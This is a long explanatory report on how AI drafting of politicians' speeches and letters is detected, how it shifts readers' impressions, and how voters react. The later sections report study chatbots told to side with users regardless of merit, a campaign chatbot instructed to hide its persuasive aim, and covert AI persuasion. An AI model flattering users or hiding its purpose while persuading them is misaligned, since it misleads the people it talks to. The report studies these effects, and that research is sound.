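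The researchers, from universities in Sweden and Scotland, trained one detector for English and one for Swedish. For each language, they took 1,400 parliamentary texts from before the chatbot era, had Google's Gemini summarize each one, and had an AI model write a new text from the summary. Because this resembles a politician giving a chatbot a few key points, the detectors learned to recognize text that AI had drafted rather than text in which it had only corrected the spelling.

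Each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, starts with a weight based on how often it appears in the two sets:

weight = (uses in AI texts − uses in human texts) / (uses in AI texts + uses in human texts)

A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of 0.5, and a word that appears only in the human texts starts at −1. The program then classifies the training paragraphs. It lowers the weights of the words in any human paragraph it wrongly flags as AI and raises the weights of those in any AI paragraph it misses. After many rounds, the researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of paragraphs.

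To judge a new text, the detector calculates a score:

score = constant + sum of (weight × number of uses)

The program also learns the constant, which shifts every score by the same amount. The detector labels a text AI-written if its score is zero or higher, and human-written otherwise.

One AI-written paragraph, a bland promise that the government would work with its partners for peace and prosperity, scored 13.6. "United Kingdom" raised the score considerably because the human authors more often wrote "UK". Changing it to "UK" reduced the score to 8.8, and replacing several more words reduced it to 2.9, still high enough to be flagged as AI-written. The score fell just below zero only when the researchers asked Gemini to make the paragraph sound more human, which also made it much shorter. A human-written paragraph about whaling scored −11.8, although it contained "constructive", a word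 with a strong AI weight. No single word decides the result, at least in a text of reasonable length.

On paragraphs held out of training, the English detector was right 95% of the time and the Swedish one 97%. They wrongly flagged 6.2% and 4.3% of human-written paragraphs, respectively. Longer texts are more likely to contain at least one such error. If a minister wrote ten paragraphs without AI and each had an independent 6.2% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be 47%. So when Suvanto and colleagues searched for texts with any AI-written paragraph, they ignored flagged paragraphs with scores close to zero, counting only those with at least 5 in English or 7 in Swedish.

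### What it found in two parliaments

The researchers then applied the detectors to 4,209 British texts and 13,565 Swedish ones, dating from 2021 to April 2026. The Swedish texts were motions, which are members' proposals to parliament. The British ones were written statements that nobody had to deliver aloud, though some news reports called them speeches and the paper sometimes calls them motions. Suvanto and colleagues chose written texts because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous speech, which AI models have trouble imitating when they generate training data. The error rates in this study therefore don't apply to detector findings about spoken debates.

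| Texts flagged | Earliest period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| British, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
| British, text as a whole | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| Swedish, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |
| Swedish, text as a whole | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the detector's flags on texts from 2021 and the 2021–22 session are almost certainly mistakes and can be used to estimate its error rate. If the British error rate stayed at 2.4%, about 13% of the statements from early 2026 contain an AI-written paragraph, assuming the detector missed none.

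The detector's error rate may have changed over time, however. The British figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, a year that was almost over when ChatGPT was released. Political vocabulary changes with events and governments, and the detector was trained on human writing from no later than 2020. Such gradual change could explain part of the rise, but hardly the jump from 8.1% in 2025 to 15.5% in 2026. The whole-text results are more reliable, since the detectors wrongly flagged only one whole text in each country in the earliest period. The two countries' rates are not directly comparable, because AI text may be easier to detect in one language than in the other.

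None of the texts disclosed AI use. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model", and read every text that contained one. The search would have missed any disclosure an office made elsewhere, such as on a member's website.

### From a flag to an accusation

Detectors vary widely in accuracy. Russell and colleagues tested several on their 300 articles. The commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged under 1%, but it missed more than half of the articles that o1-pro had written to sound human. Binoculars, a freely available detector, caught only 7% of those o1-pro articles.

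Even a good detector can be wrong about many of the texts it flags. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the texts that AI wrote. The table shows the results for 1,000 texts with a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 2% of human-written texts.

| | If AI wrote 10% | If AI wrote 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
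| Human texts flagged | 18 of 900 | About 20 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. When AI texts are rare, though, the small fraction of human texts that it gets wrong outnumbers the AI texts that it catches. In general:

P(AI, given a flag) = (0.90 × base rate) / (0.90 × base rate + 0.02 × (1 − base rate))

People's hunches are much less reliable. With a base rate of 10%, an accusation of AI use from one of the lecturers who read the German excerpts would be right only about 15% of the time.

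An estimate for a whole parliament can allow for these errors. If the imaginary detector flags 10.8% of the texts, correcting for its false flags and the AI texts it misses gives the true figure of 10%, since (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.10. Nobody can make the same correction for one named speaker, because either AI wrote the speech or it didn't. A reporter who names a speaker because of a single flag has about a one in six chance of accusing an innocent person when AI writes 10% of the texts, and a more than two in three chance when it writes 1%.

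The more speeches someone gives, the more likely a detector is to flag one falsely. Someone who writes every word of 50 speeches has a 64% chance of at least one false flag, if the detector's errors are independent. A newspaper that tests hundreds of legislators and names anyone with a flagged speech will therefore probably name some who never used AI. Flags on 20 of the 50 speeches would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce about one. But the errors may not be independent, because a person's style stays much the same from speech to speech. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against people who write in a second language, which could affect every speech a legislator or diplomat writes in one.

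The right base rate for a particular person is also unknown. A member who has publicly praised chatbots as a writing aid is more likely to use one than a member who reads from handwritten notes, so the same flag should be stronger evidence against the first. Direct evidence is far better than a flag or a reputation. A chatbot's reply left in the text, as in Oliver's speech, has almost no innocent explanation, and a draft's editing history might clear someone who wrote it alone.

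Even when a detector correctly flags a text as AI-written, the result doesn't show who used the AI. Officials usually draft British ministers' written statements, so a minister could approve a paragraph without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. An accusation that the minister used AI would then be false.

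## How AI drafting changes the message and the impression of the speaker

Listeners seldom notice AI drafting, so it matters whether the text gives them the same impression of the speaker as the speaker's own words would have. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political opinions with and without AI, and had 11,091 others judge the texts without knowing which had been written with AI.

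### One opinion, two versions

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models (from the ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek families) then wrote its own version from the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph. Participants edited the AI version until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose whether they would rather use it or their own paragraph to explain themselves.

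Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of these they said the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's just to save effort.

Readers then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 questions. The researchers kept the writers' edits and left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, so the comparison covers text that people were willing to put their names to.

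| Readers' impression | Average change with AI (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

With AI help, writers also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. Some of these changes may reflect better writing, and a paragraph that seems more informative may contain more information. But when Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, they found that AI help made the impressions less accurate.

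AI raised the apparent confidence of writers whose own paragraphs sounded unusually unsure by 18.3 points, compared with 2.6 points for those who already sounded very confident. If the same happens in a legislature, a new member who barely understands a bill will sound nearly as sure of it as a colleague who has worked on it for years.

The distortion also depended on what the AI received. On average across the 20 questions with a 100-point scale, impressions moved by 10.5 points when the AI had only the rating and by 10.2 when it had the bullet points, even though these contained the writer's own reasons. Impressions moved by 6.0 points when the AI was told to "improve" the full paragraph and by 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it.

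### Firmer or vaguer

For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. People who had the chatbot write much of their essay took a neutral position 69% more often than people without a chatbot. They also felt that the essay was less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with it. They had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question from the start.

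Both results make sense if chatbots strengthen any position they are given and hedge when they are given none. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study always gave the chatbot at least a rating, whereas someone writing about money and happiness could paste in only the question. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, a legislator who asks for a speech about an energy bill may get a balanced essay, and one who asks for a speech against the bill may get one that makes them sound more opposed than they are.

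Even light AI editing can change what a text means. Abdulhai and colleagues had AI models revise 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars. One student had argued that the "perks" did not outweigh the "cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. A model told to fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have led them to change more than the grammar, but a minister's office that asked for a proofread would not expect a new argument. In the money essays, however, people who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote much like people who did not have one.

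### Imitations that seemed more authentic than the originals

An AI system that has to guess a politician's position will sometimes get it wrong. For *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo answer the same questions in the role of each panellist, giving it only the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article. They then asked 948 British adults, who believed that all the answers were real, to judge them.

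Participants rated the AI imitations as more coherent and relevant than the real answers, and more likely to have come from the named person. This last difference shrank when they saw the real answer alongside the imitation or read a short biography of the speaker, but it didn't disappear. Participants gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong person, so they weren't just accepting everything.

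The comparison favours the AI, because the panellists spoke live and participants read their words as text. People ramble when they speak without a script, and they often say "I think", which the AI rarely did. A prepared speech would probably have done better against the imitations.

Participants judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these 255 pairs and found that in 13 the AI had taken a different position from the real person. If the other pairs are similar, the AI misstated the person's position in about 13% of all the answers. Because the sample is small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 19%, or higher if the AI also changed the person's position in some pairs that participants didn't judge to be different. Authenticity ratings were nearly unrelated to how closely an imitation matched the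 real answer, so they were almost no help in spotting these errors.

In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the AI answered the question and the real panellist did not, while the reverse happened only twice. Politicians sometimes avoid a question because their party hasn't agreed on an answer. An AI draft that supplies one could commit the party to it.

None of the panellists saw or approved these answers, so the answers resemble an unreviewed draft made from a one-line request. The 13% is a rough guide to how many wrong positions a reviewer would have to catch, not how many would reach the public. An aide who told the AI what the politician thinks would presumably get fewer wrong positions.

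### Why hidden help can raise trust

Röttger and colleagues ran two studies with 8,798 more readers, without mentioning AI, to find out whether the changed impressions affect what people do and think. In one, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph they read and decided how much of it to give the paragraph's author. They believed that the author would receive three times that amount and could return any of it, so giving more showed more trust. In the other, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it.

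The researchers used pairs of paragraphs from the main study. AI had changed readers' impressions very little in half of the pairs and a great deal in the other half.

| Advantage of the AI version | AI changed impressions little | AI changed impressions a lot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money entrusted, out of 20p | 0.58p | 2.49p | 1.56p |
| Extra shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale | None detectable | 2.87 points | 1.41 points |

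Röttger and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from distortion rather than from AI help as such. However, they did not assign the amount of distortion at random. AI changed weak writing most, so the human paragraphs in the high-distortion pairs were probably worse, and readers may have preferred competent prose. If so, a minister with a good speechwriter would gain little from switching to a chatbot. In Keenan and colleagues' study, readers even rated undisclosed ChatGPT posts below posts by experts.

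These results don't conflict with the disclosure penalty, since these readers didn't know about the AI and were responding only to its wording. For a politician who switches to AI drafting and admits it, both effects apply:

overall change in trust = gain from the AI's wording − disclosure penalty

Using AI to write messages can both improve and harm the impression a speaker makes, even within the same conversation. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* studied 219 pairs of people who exchanged messages through an app that offered some of them AI-written replies. People thought better of partners who used these replies, but worse of partners they suspected of using them. A politician who doesn't disclose AI use gets the benefit without the penalty, at least until someone exposes it. Nobody has measured both effects on the same scale for a politician,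 so it is unclear which is larger.

### Losing trust without losing the argument

Labeling a message as AI-generated can lower trust in the speaker without making the message less likely to change listeners' opinions. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies: geoengineering research, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for content. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third got no information about the author. This appears to be the experiment behind the PsyPost report mentioned earlier.

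Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label made no detectable difference to this rise, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the rise by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Almost everyone in the labelled groups believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. However, older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

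An argument can persuade listeners who distrust the speaker, because they can weigh its reasons for themselves. A voter who hears that a toll reduced traffic in a neighbouring city can find this convincing and still think the speaker lazy for having a chatbot write it. If the same speaker claims to have spent a week talking to commuters, the voter has only the speaker's word for it, so lower trust should matter more. Trust also seems to matter more for AI-generated pictures, presumably because a picture persuades mainly as evidence that something happened. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on such pictures reduced belief in what they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments.

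Gallegos and colleagues used factual messages in their experiment and chose topics on which few people had firm views. They note that the result applies mainly to messages without a named author. Voters judge a known politician's speech partly by their opinion of the politician, so a label could matter more for such a speech.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both people's trust in a chatbot and its influence on them. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by up to 0.18 standard deviations. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from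 no change. But the margin of error allows a fall of about 0.2, so the warning may have reduced the chatbot's influence a little too.

Telling people a message's purpose can protect them better than telling them that AI wrote it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot about a policy it was instructed to promote. Opinions moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side with no notice and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, the shift was 6.3 points. Participants who saw this notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

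The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone without a label also knew that they were talking to an AI. People listening to a minister's speech may not know that AI helped draft it, but they do know that the minister wants to persuade them. Disclosing this help might change their opinion of the minister, but there is little reason to expect it to make them more careful about the argument.

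Opinion shifts measured within minutes may also not last. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a chatbot that covertly argued for one side on universal basic income had little effect on people's views over two months.

### When AI is the messenger

In some experiments, people respond better to a message when they think it comes from AI. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,116 people read arguments against their own views on healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but some believed an AI model had written it, while others believed it came from another participant, an expert, a social media influencer or an advocacy group.

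Participants thought the AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them, even compared with the expert. Those who read about vaccination or gun control were more open to the opposing position when it came from AI, and in the gun-control experiment they also felt slightly warmer towards people who held it. Tormala's explanation, in Walsh (2025), *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, is that people dismiss a human opponent because they assume the opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win.

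A politician can't expect the same benefit from admitting to AI help. In these experiments, the AI didn't seem to represent anyone. When a party leader delivers an AI-drafted argument, it still expresses the leader's position and the leader still wants votes, so an opponent's supporters have all their usual reasons to dismiss it.

AI can also lose its reputation for neutrality. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One version added a picture of OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman with a politician from that party. These warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. The preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), reports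 that the version with the picture also reduced support for politicians using AI to research policy. These results suggest that an AI-written text is unlikely to seem neutral when a partisan reads it out.

People do not always prefer AI as a source. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concluded that the chatbots succeeded "not because of but despite being perceived as AI".

### What human review can and can't guarantee

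Every writer in Röttger and colleagues' main study reviewed the AI text before readers saw it, but the distortions remained. Writers welcomed some of them. On average, they rated how happy they were for AI to make their writing seem clearer at 81 out of 100. The average was only 35 for making it seem more politically extreme, yet most writers approved paragraphs without editing them.

To find out whether writers simply didn't know about the problem, the researchers repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. Some had to click through a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, before editing and again before choosing a version. The warnings had no detectable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it. But the warnings described AI in general and did not point to any sentence that overstated the writer's view, so a more specific warning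 might work better.

Another 769 writers tested two technical fixes. The first added 113 words to the AI's instructions, telling it to preserve the writer's position. Apparent extremity rose by 6.2 points with these instructions and 7.4 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The second fix used two models trained on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used a writer's bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The system then generated several AI paragraphs and picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph.

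This cut the increase to 3.4 points, but writers liked the results less, preferring the AI version in 49% of cases rather than 59%. The chosen paragraphs also made their writers seem less clear and less confident than ordinary AI text did. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to make writers seem less extreme while keeping them clear and confident. AI companies have little commercial reason to offer a tool that fewer people like.

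Reviewing an AI draft may also change what the reviewer thinks. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with an AI tool that suggested how to continue, and analysed logs of 1,291 such writing sessions. The researchers had designed the tool to argue for one side. Writers often began judging its suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on what it offered. They didn't notice its influence, and they felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A politician who starts from a chatbot's draft may be swayed in the same way.

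Human review establishes that someone with authority has accepted the words. An attentive reviewer can delete a chatbot's stray remark, and one who also knows the subject and the agreed position can correct a false figure or an unintended commitment. Disclosure rules that give legal weight to human review rely on this kind of checking.

Even after human review, an AI-drafted text may still be more or less certain, extreme or warm than what the representative would have written unaided. Suvanto and colleagues also warn that AI wording in parliamentary texts may not reflect what the named author intended. Röttger and colleagues call human review "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing, though they accept that people with more at stake may edit more carefully than their volunteers did. Several officials may check a minister's statement, but they are more likely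 to look for errors of fact and policy than to check whether it overstates the minister's certainty.

A representative could guard against this by noting their position, and how sure they are of it, before opening the AI's draft. Writing a full draft and then having AI rewrite it would help more, roughly halving the distortion by Röttger and colleagues' figures. But it would use up much of the time AI drafting is supposed to save.

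## Political speech

Legislators rarely say that a chatbot wrote their speech, so estimates of how often this happens come mainly from the wording of official records. In September 2026 *The Economist* compared legislatures in several countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It ran speeches, questions and comments of more than 100 words through Pangram, one of the detectors that Russell and colleagues had tested on news and magazine articles. According to The Canadian Press, a news agency, Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what Canadian MPs said in late 2025, the second-highest rate in the comparison. Smith reports that the rate was about a tenth in the British House of Commons and higher in the House of Lords. Members of the Lords have very little staff, which may partly explain the difference.

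### Can the detector be right about debates?

Smith thought the Canadian figure looked high, because detectors make mistakes and Canadian MPs recite so many talking points. Software that looks for formulaic wording might well flag a party script as AI-written.

If Pangram were as accurate on debates as on the articles in Russell and colleagues' study, and it flagged 10% of speeches, about 8% would actually be AI-written. Errors could explain the entire British figure only if Pangram wrongly flagged about one in ten human-written speeches.

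Allen tested for such errors in Wales by running 600 samples of speech from the Senedd through Pangram, half of them from before ChatGPT's release. He paired each later sample with an earlier one of about the same length and from the same type of business. Pangram flagged none of the 300 earlier samples and 43 of the 300 later ones as wholly or partly AI-written.

A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of such speeches would have only a 5% chance of classifying 300 of them without a mistake, so Pangram's error rate on the older speeches was probably below 1%. Many of those speeches were dull texts that a researcher had written for the member, and Pangram still classified them as human. This weakens Smith's objection but doesn't refute it. Companies often train detectors on human writing from before 2022, and if Pangram's training data included the Senedd's published record, Pangram would do better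 on old speeches than on new ones.

Among the later samples, Pangram flagged 1% of those from 2024–25, 15% of those from early 2026 and 27% of those from after the Senedd election in May 2026. These percentages give a total of 43 flagged samples only if each period supplied 100. With a sample that small, the last figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 36%. The election also enlarged the chamber from 60 members to 96, so some of the rise may come from newcomers who already used chatbots rather than from returning members changing their habits.

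Allen could test only speeches in English, because Pangram doesn't handle Welsh. His samples were not meant to represent everything members say. He found signs of AI in prepared answers by government ministers, both before and after the election. Ministers have civil servants to write for them, so a shortage of staff can't be the only reason for using AI.

### Counting words in Congress

For *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record* (Gillham, 2026), Originality.ai checked all 21,388 eligible remarks of more than 100 words that members of the US Congress made on the House and Senate floors between January 2025 and mid-August 2026. It classified 2,099 of them as probably AI-written. Gillham runs the company, which sells an AI-text detector, and so has a commercial interest in finding AI.

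| Legislature | Period | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian House of Commons | Late 2025 | Up to 20% |
| British House of Commons | *The Economist*'s 2026 analysis | About 10% |
| Senedd | 2024–25 | 1% |
| Senedd | Early 2026 | 15% |
| Senedd | After the May 2026 election | 27% |
| US Congress | 2025 | 8.4% |
| US Congress | 2026, to mid-August | 12.2% |

The congressional figures include no speeches from before ChatGPT, so they don't show how often this detector wrongly flags politicians' human-written speeches. The increase is more informative than the share in either year. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written speeches in both years, the true share would be well below 12%, but it would still have risen.

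A cruder method is to count words that chatbots overuse. Anyone can repeat such a count without relying on a company's software. For each word, the analyst compares its frequency in a given year with its average over a baseline period:

score = (frequency that year − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

A count of words in about ten years of congressional speeches found that AI-typical words, as a group, had risen more than 3 standard deviations above their usual frequency, mainly in the House of Representatives. Analysts often treat a rise that large as too big to be ordinary variation. For example, if a word usually appears 10 times per million words, with a standard deviation of 2, and then appears 20 times, it has risen by 5 standard deviations.

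On the days when these words were most concentrated, they appeared mostly in short tributes and in speeches supporting uncontroversial bills that were likely to pass. The tributes honoured retiring officials, local artists or fire crews, and members of both parties praised their "unwavering" commitment in almost identical terms. Members seem to use AI most where a speech has little influence on the outcome. This is reassuring for legislation, but people honoured in a tribute might want the member to have put some thought into it.

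The word count can't show that AI wrote any particular speech. Tributes were full of stock phrases long before chatbots, and people have begun to use words typical of chatbots in unscripted talk. Members also inserted some of the tributes into the record in writing, without reading them aloud. The scores fell somewhat in 2025, probably because newer models use different words, so a fixed word list will miss more AI text over time.

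A count of a single phrase is even weaker evidence of AI use. Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that his team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" during debates, listening for openings such as "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome found 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in both Houses of Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. But 2024 is a poor baseline because the election closed Parliament for several weeks. The election also brought in more than 300 new MPs, who may have favoured formal openings. The 2025 count is a little under three times the 2023 count. The increase is suspicious, but MPs may have picked up the phrase from colleagues.

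Accounts from politicians and their staff make the detector results more credible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff use AI to write speeches and news releases, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Markwardt's *Die Macht der Computer und die Ohnmacht der Politik* ("The power of computers and the powerlessness of politics", 2026) reports that speechwriters for leading German politicians say AI has long been helping them write.

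Much of this use would not show up in a count. The Canadian MP Luc Berthold told reporters that he uses AI for research and will probably keep a sentence if it is "really good". His colleague Scott Reid asked a chatbot during question period which rule a heckler was breaking. A detector would probably miss both uses, and few voters would mind Reid's. The counts mainly capture speeches in which AI supplied long passages. These seem to make up roughly one in ten prepared speeches in Britain and the United States, and the share is rising.

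### The digital minister's speeches

In June 2026 the German weekly *Die Zeit* reported that AI had apparently written large parts of several of Karsten Wildberger's speeches and two newspaper articles under his name (Schach, 2026, *»Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung«*, "The comfortable feeling of a coherent story"). Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs, had told the paper the previous December that he often spent an hour or two a day with chatbots. The article suggested that some of the minister's staff, such as the speechwriters, might have overdone their use of AI.

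*Die Zeit* ran 30 of the speeches through Pangram, which classified one as entirely AI-written and seven as partly so, according to a summary on the Russian technology site Ferra. Wildberger gave the speech classified as entirely AI-written at the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, according to Kurier's *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben* (2026). Pangram also attributed to AI nearly all of an article in the business daily *Handelsblatt* and most of one in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung*, a national Sunday paper.

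Eight flagged speeches out of 30 would be hard to explain by chance, since a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human texts would be expected to flag fewer than one in a set of 30. A ministry spokesman also confirmed that Wildberger used AI as a working tool and that AI had helped with the texts *Die Zeit* named. He added that responsibility always stayed with a human, who had to "check, change and decide".

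The ministry also said it had not mentioned the AI help because it regarded AI as an aid comparable to a word processor or a research system, according to a report by the German news agency dpa on the Ukrainian news site European Pravda. In the same report, the spokesman described AI as a "sparring partner" for ordering thoughts, rephrasing, and shortening and structuring texts. People checked and approved everything before publication. In dpa's English version, carried by Bernama (2026), the spokesman added that Germany must quickly learn to use AI "in a productive yet measured way".

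This is the speechwriting view, stated by a government. It leaves open how much the AI did. Calling the AI a sparring partner suggests that it helped with an existing draft, while a speech that a detector attributes entirely to AI suggests that no human draft survived. Both could be accurate if officials chose the arguments and a chatbot wrote the prose. A detector can't show whether that happened, but the ministry could by publishing the notes and drafts behind one of the speeches.

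The comparison with a word processor is less convincing, because a word processor doesn't propose arguments and nobody has to check its output for invented facts. The spokesman himself said the ministry's reviewers were looking for that kind of error.

Editors were the first to act. *Handelsblatt* took its article down, then restored it with a note about the AI help, and the Sunday paper removed the one it had published, according to Kammer (2026), in *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline*. The editors must have known that busy ministers don't write all their own guest articles, but they evidently expected a human author, whether the minister or an aide, and treated AI as a breach of that expectation. *Handelsblatt*'s note disclosed the AI help only after it had been exposed, and Wildberger remained answerable for the same article.

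Members of parliament also took up the matter in *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung*, a Bundestag paper on the federal government's use of generative AI. The paper cites *Die Zeit*'s finding that AI had probably produced passages in four speeches to the Bundestag, and the spokesman's admission that the ministry had not told newspaper editors about the AI help.

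Like Wildberger, Mario Voigt, the premier of the German state of Thuringia, had recently acknowledged using AI in his communications, Kurier noted. No poll seems to have measured whether the story reduced public support for Wildberger. He would also be an unusual test case, because he came to the ministry from business rather than by winning a seat, and voters may expect a digital minister to use AI. The same revelation might have done more harm to a minister for families or culture.

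### Replies to constituents

The practical case for AI is strongest in correspondence, because legislators write to far more people than they address in the chamber. Reader told PoliticsHome that he receives more than 500 emails a week, from campaign petitions to complicated legal questions, and considers AI necessary for dealing with them. At ten minutes each, 500 replies would take about 83 hours, or the working week of two full-time employees. If AI drafted the replies and a person spent two minutes checking each one, the work would take about 17 hours. These times are illustrative, but they show why an office with three or four staff would be tempted to use AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that congressional offices also use AI to sort mail before anyone answers it.

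In *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested how people react to AI-drafted replies from legislators. People received these more favourably than generic automatic responses, provided that a human had overseen the drafting, but poor AI replies could damage confidence in the legislator. Language models now make obvious mistakes less often than they did then, so clumsy wording may be less of a concern, but factual errors still matter. A fluent letter that gives a constituent the wrong deadline for an immigration appeal can do more harm than a clumsy one with the same error, because the constituent is more likely to rely on it.

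Most experiments on the disclosure penalty compare an AI-assisted message with one that the sender wrote alone. But a constituent who writes to a busy legislator will more often get a form letter, a reply from an aide weeks later, or nothing. Compared with these, a relevant answer that AI drafted and an aide checked may well raise trust, even if the constituent would have valued a personal letter more.

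That argument works best for requests for information. A person who signs one of a thousand identical petition emails probably wants to know how the member will vote, but someone who writes several pages about a disabled son's school place wants the member to know about it. If AI sorts the letter, summarizes it and drafts the answer, the member may sign a sympathetic reply without learning of the case. The constituent gets an answer, but the legislator loses one of the main ways to find out what is going wrong for people in the district. Staff who handle all the mail can cause the same loss, although an aide who reads forty letters about the same school is likely to mention it to the member.

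### What voters say

In *The Economist*'s polling, mentioned earlier, British voters strongly disapproved of politicians who write with AI. A survey of people in Britain and Japan by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), which asked about decisions rather than speeches, found respondents more willing to let MPs take advice from AI than to let AI decide in MPs' place. The two results would fit together if people object most when AI seems to do the part of the job they elected someone to do. Voters may think of a speech as part of that job and research as preparation for it.

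Polls like these measure a reaction to AI use by itself, whereas voters also consider taxes, the local hospital and the parties they dislike. Respondents may also misjudge their own reactions, as participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study did. Stated disapproval could therefore overstate or understate the effect on votes.

### From disapproval to lost votes

The best-known experiments on this suggest that voters can intensely dislike a campaign's use of AI without punishing the party. In *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (2024), Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke reported a survey and two experiments with 7,635 Americans. They distinguished between using AI to run the campaign's internal operations, to reach voters, and to deceive people, for instance with fabricated recordings. People disliked most uses, especially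 deception. But reading about a party's deceptive use of AI did not substantially lower either supporters' or opponents' opinion of that party.

Partisanship plausibly explains the reactions of both groups. Supporters have many other reasons to like their party and can excuse one bad practice, while opponents already rate it so low that their rating can't fall much further. If fabricated recordings harm a party so little, a speech drafted by a chatbot should harm it even less.

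The comparison may not hold for individual politicians, however. People's opinion of a national party rests on years of experience, and they may blame a deceptive video on an anonymous campaign worker. AI drafting reflects on a particular person, suggesting that they didn't do the thinking or can't find the words. A legislator's personal standing could therefore fall while the party's stayed the same. Researchers appear to have rarely tested this by telling voters that AI wrote a named candidate's speeches and then asking them to vote.

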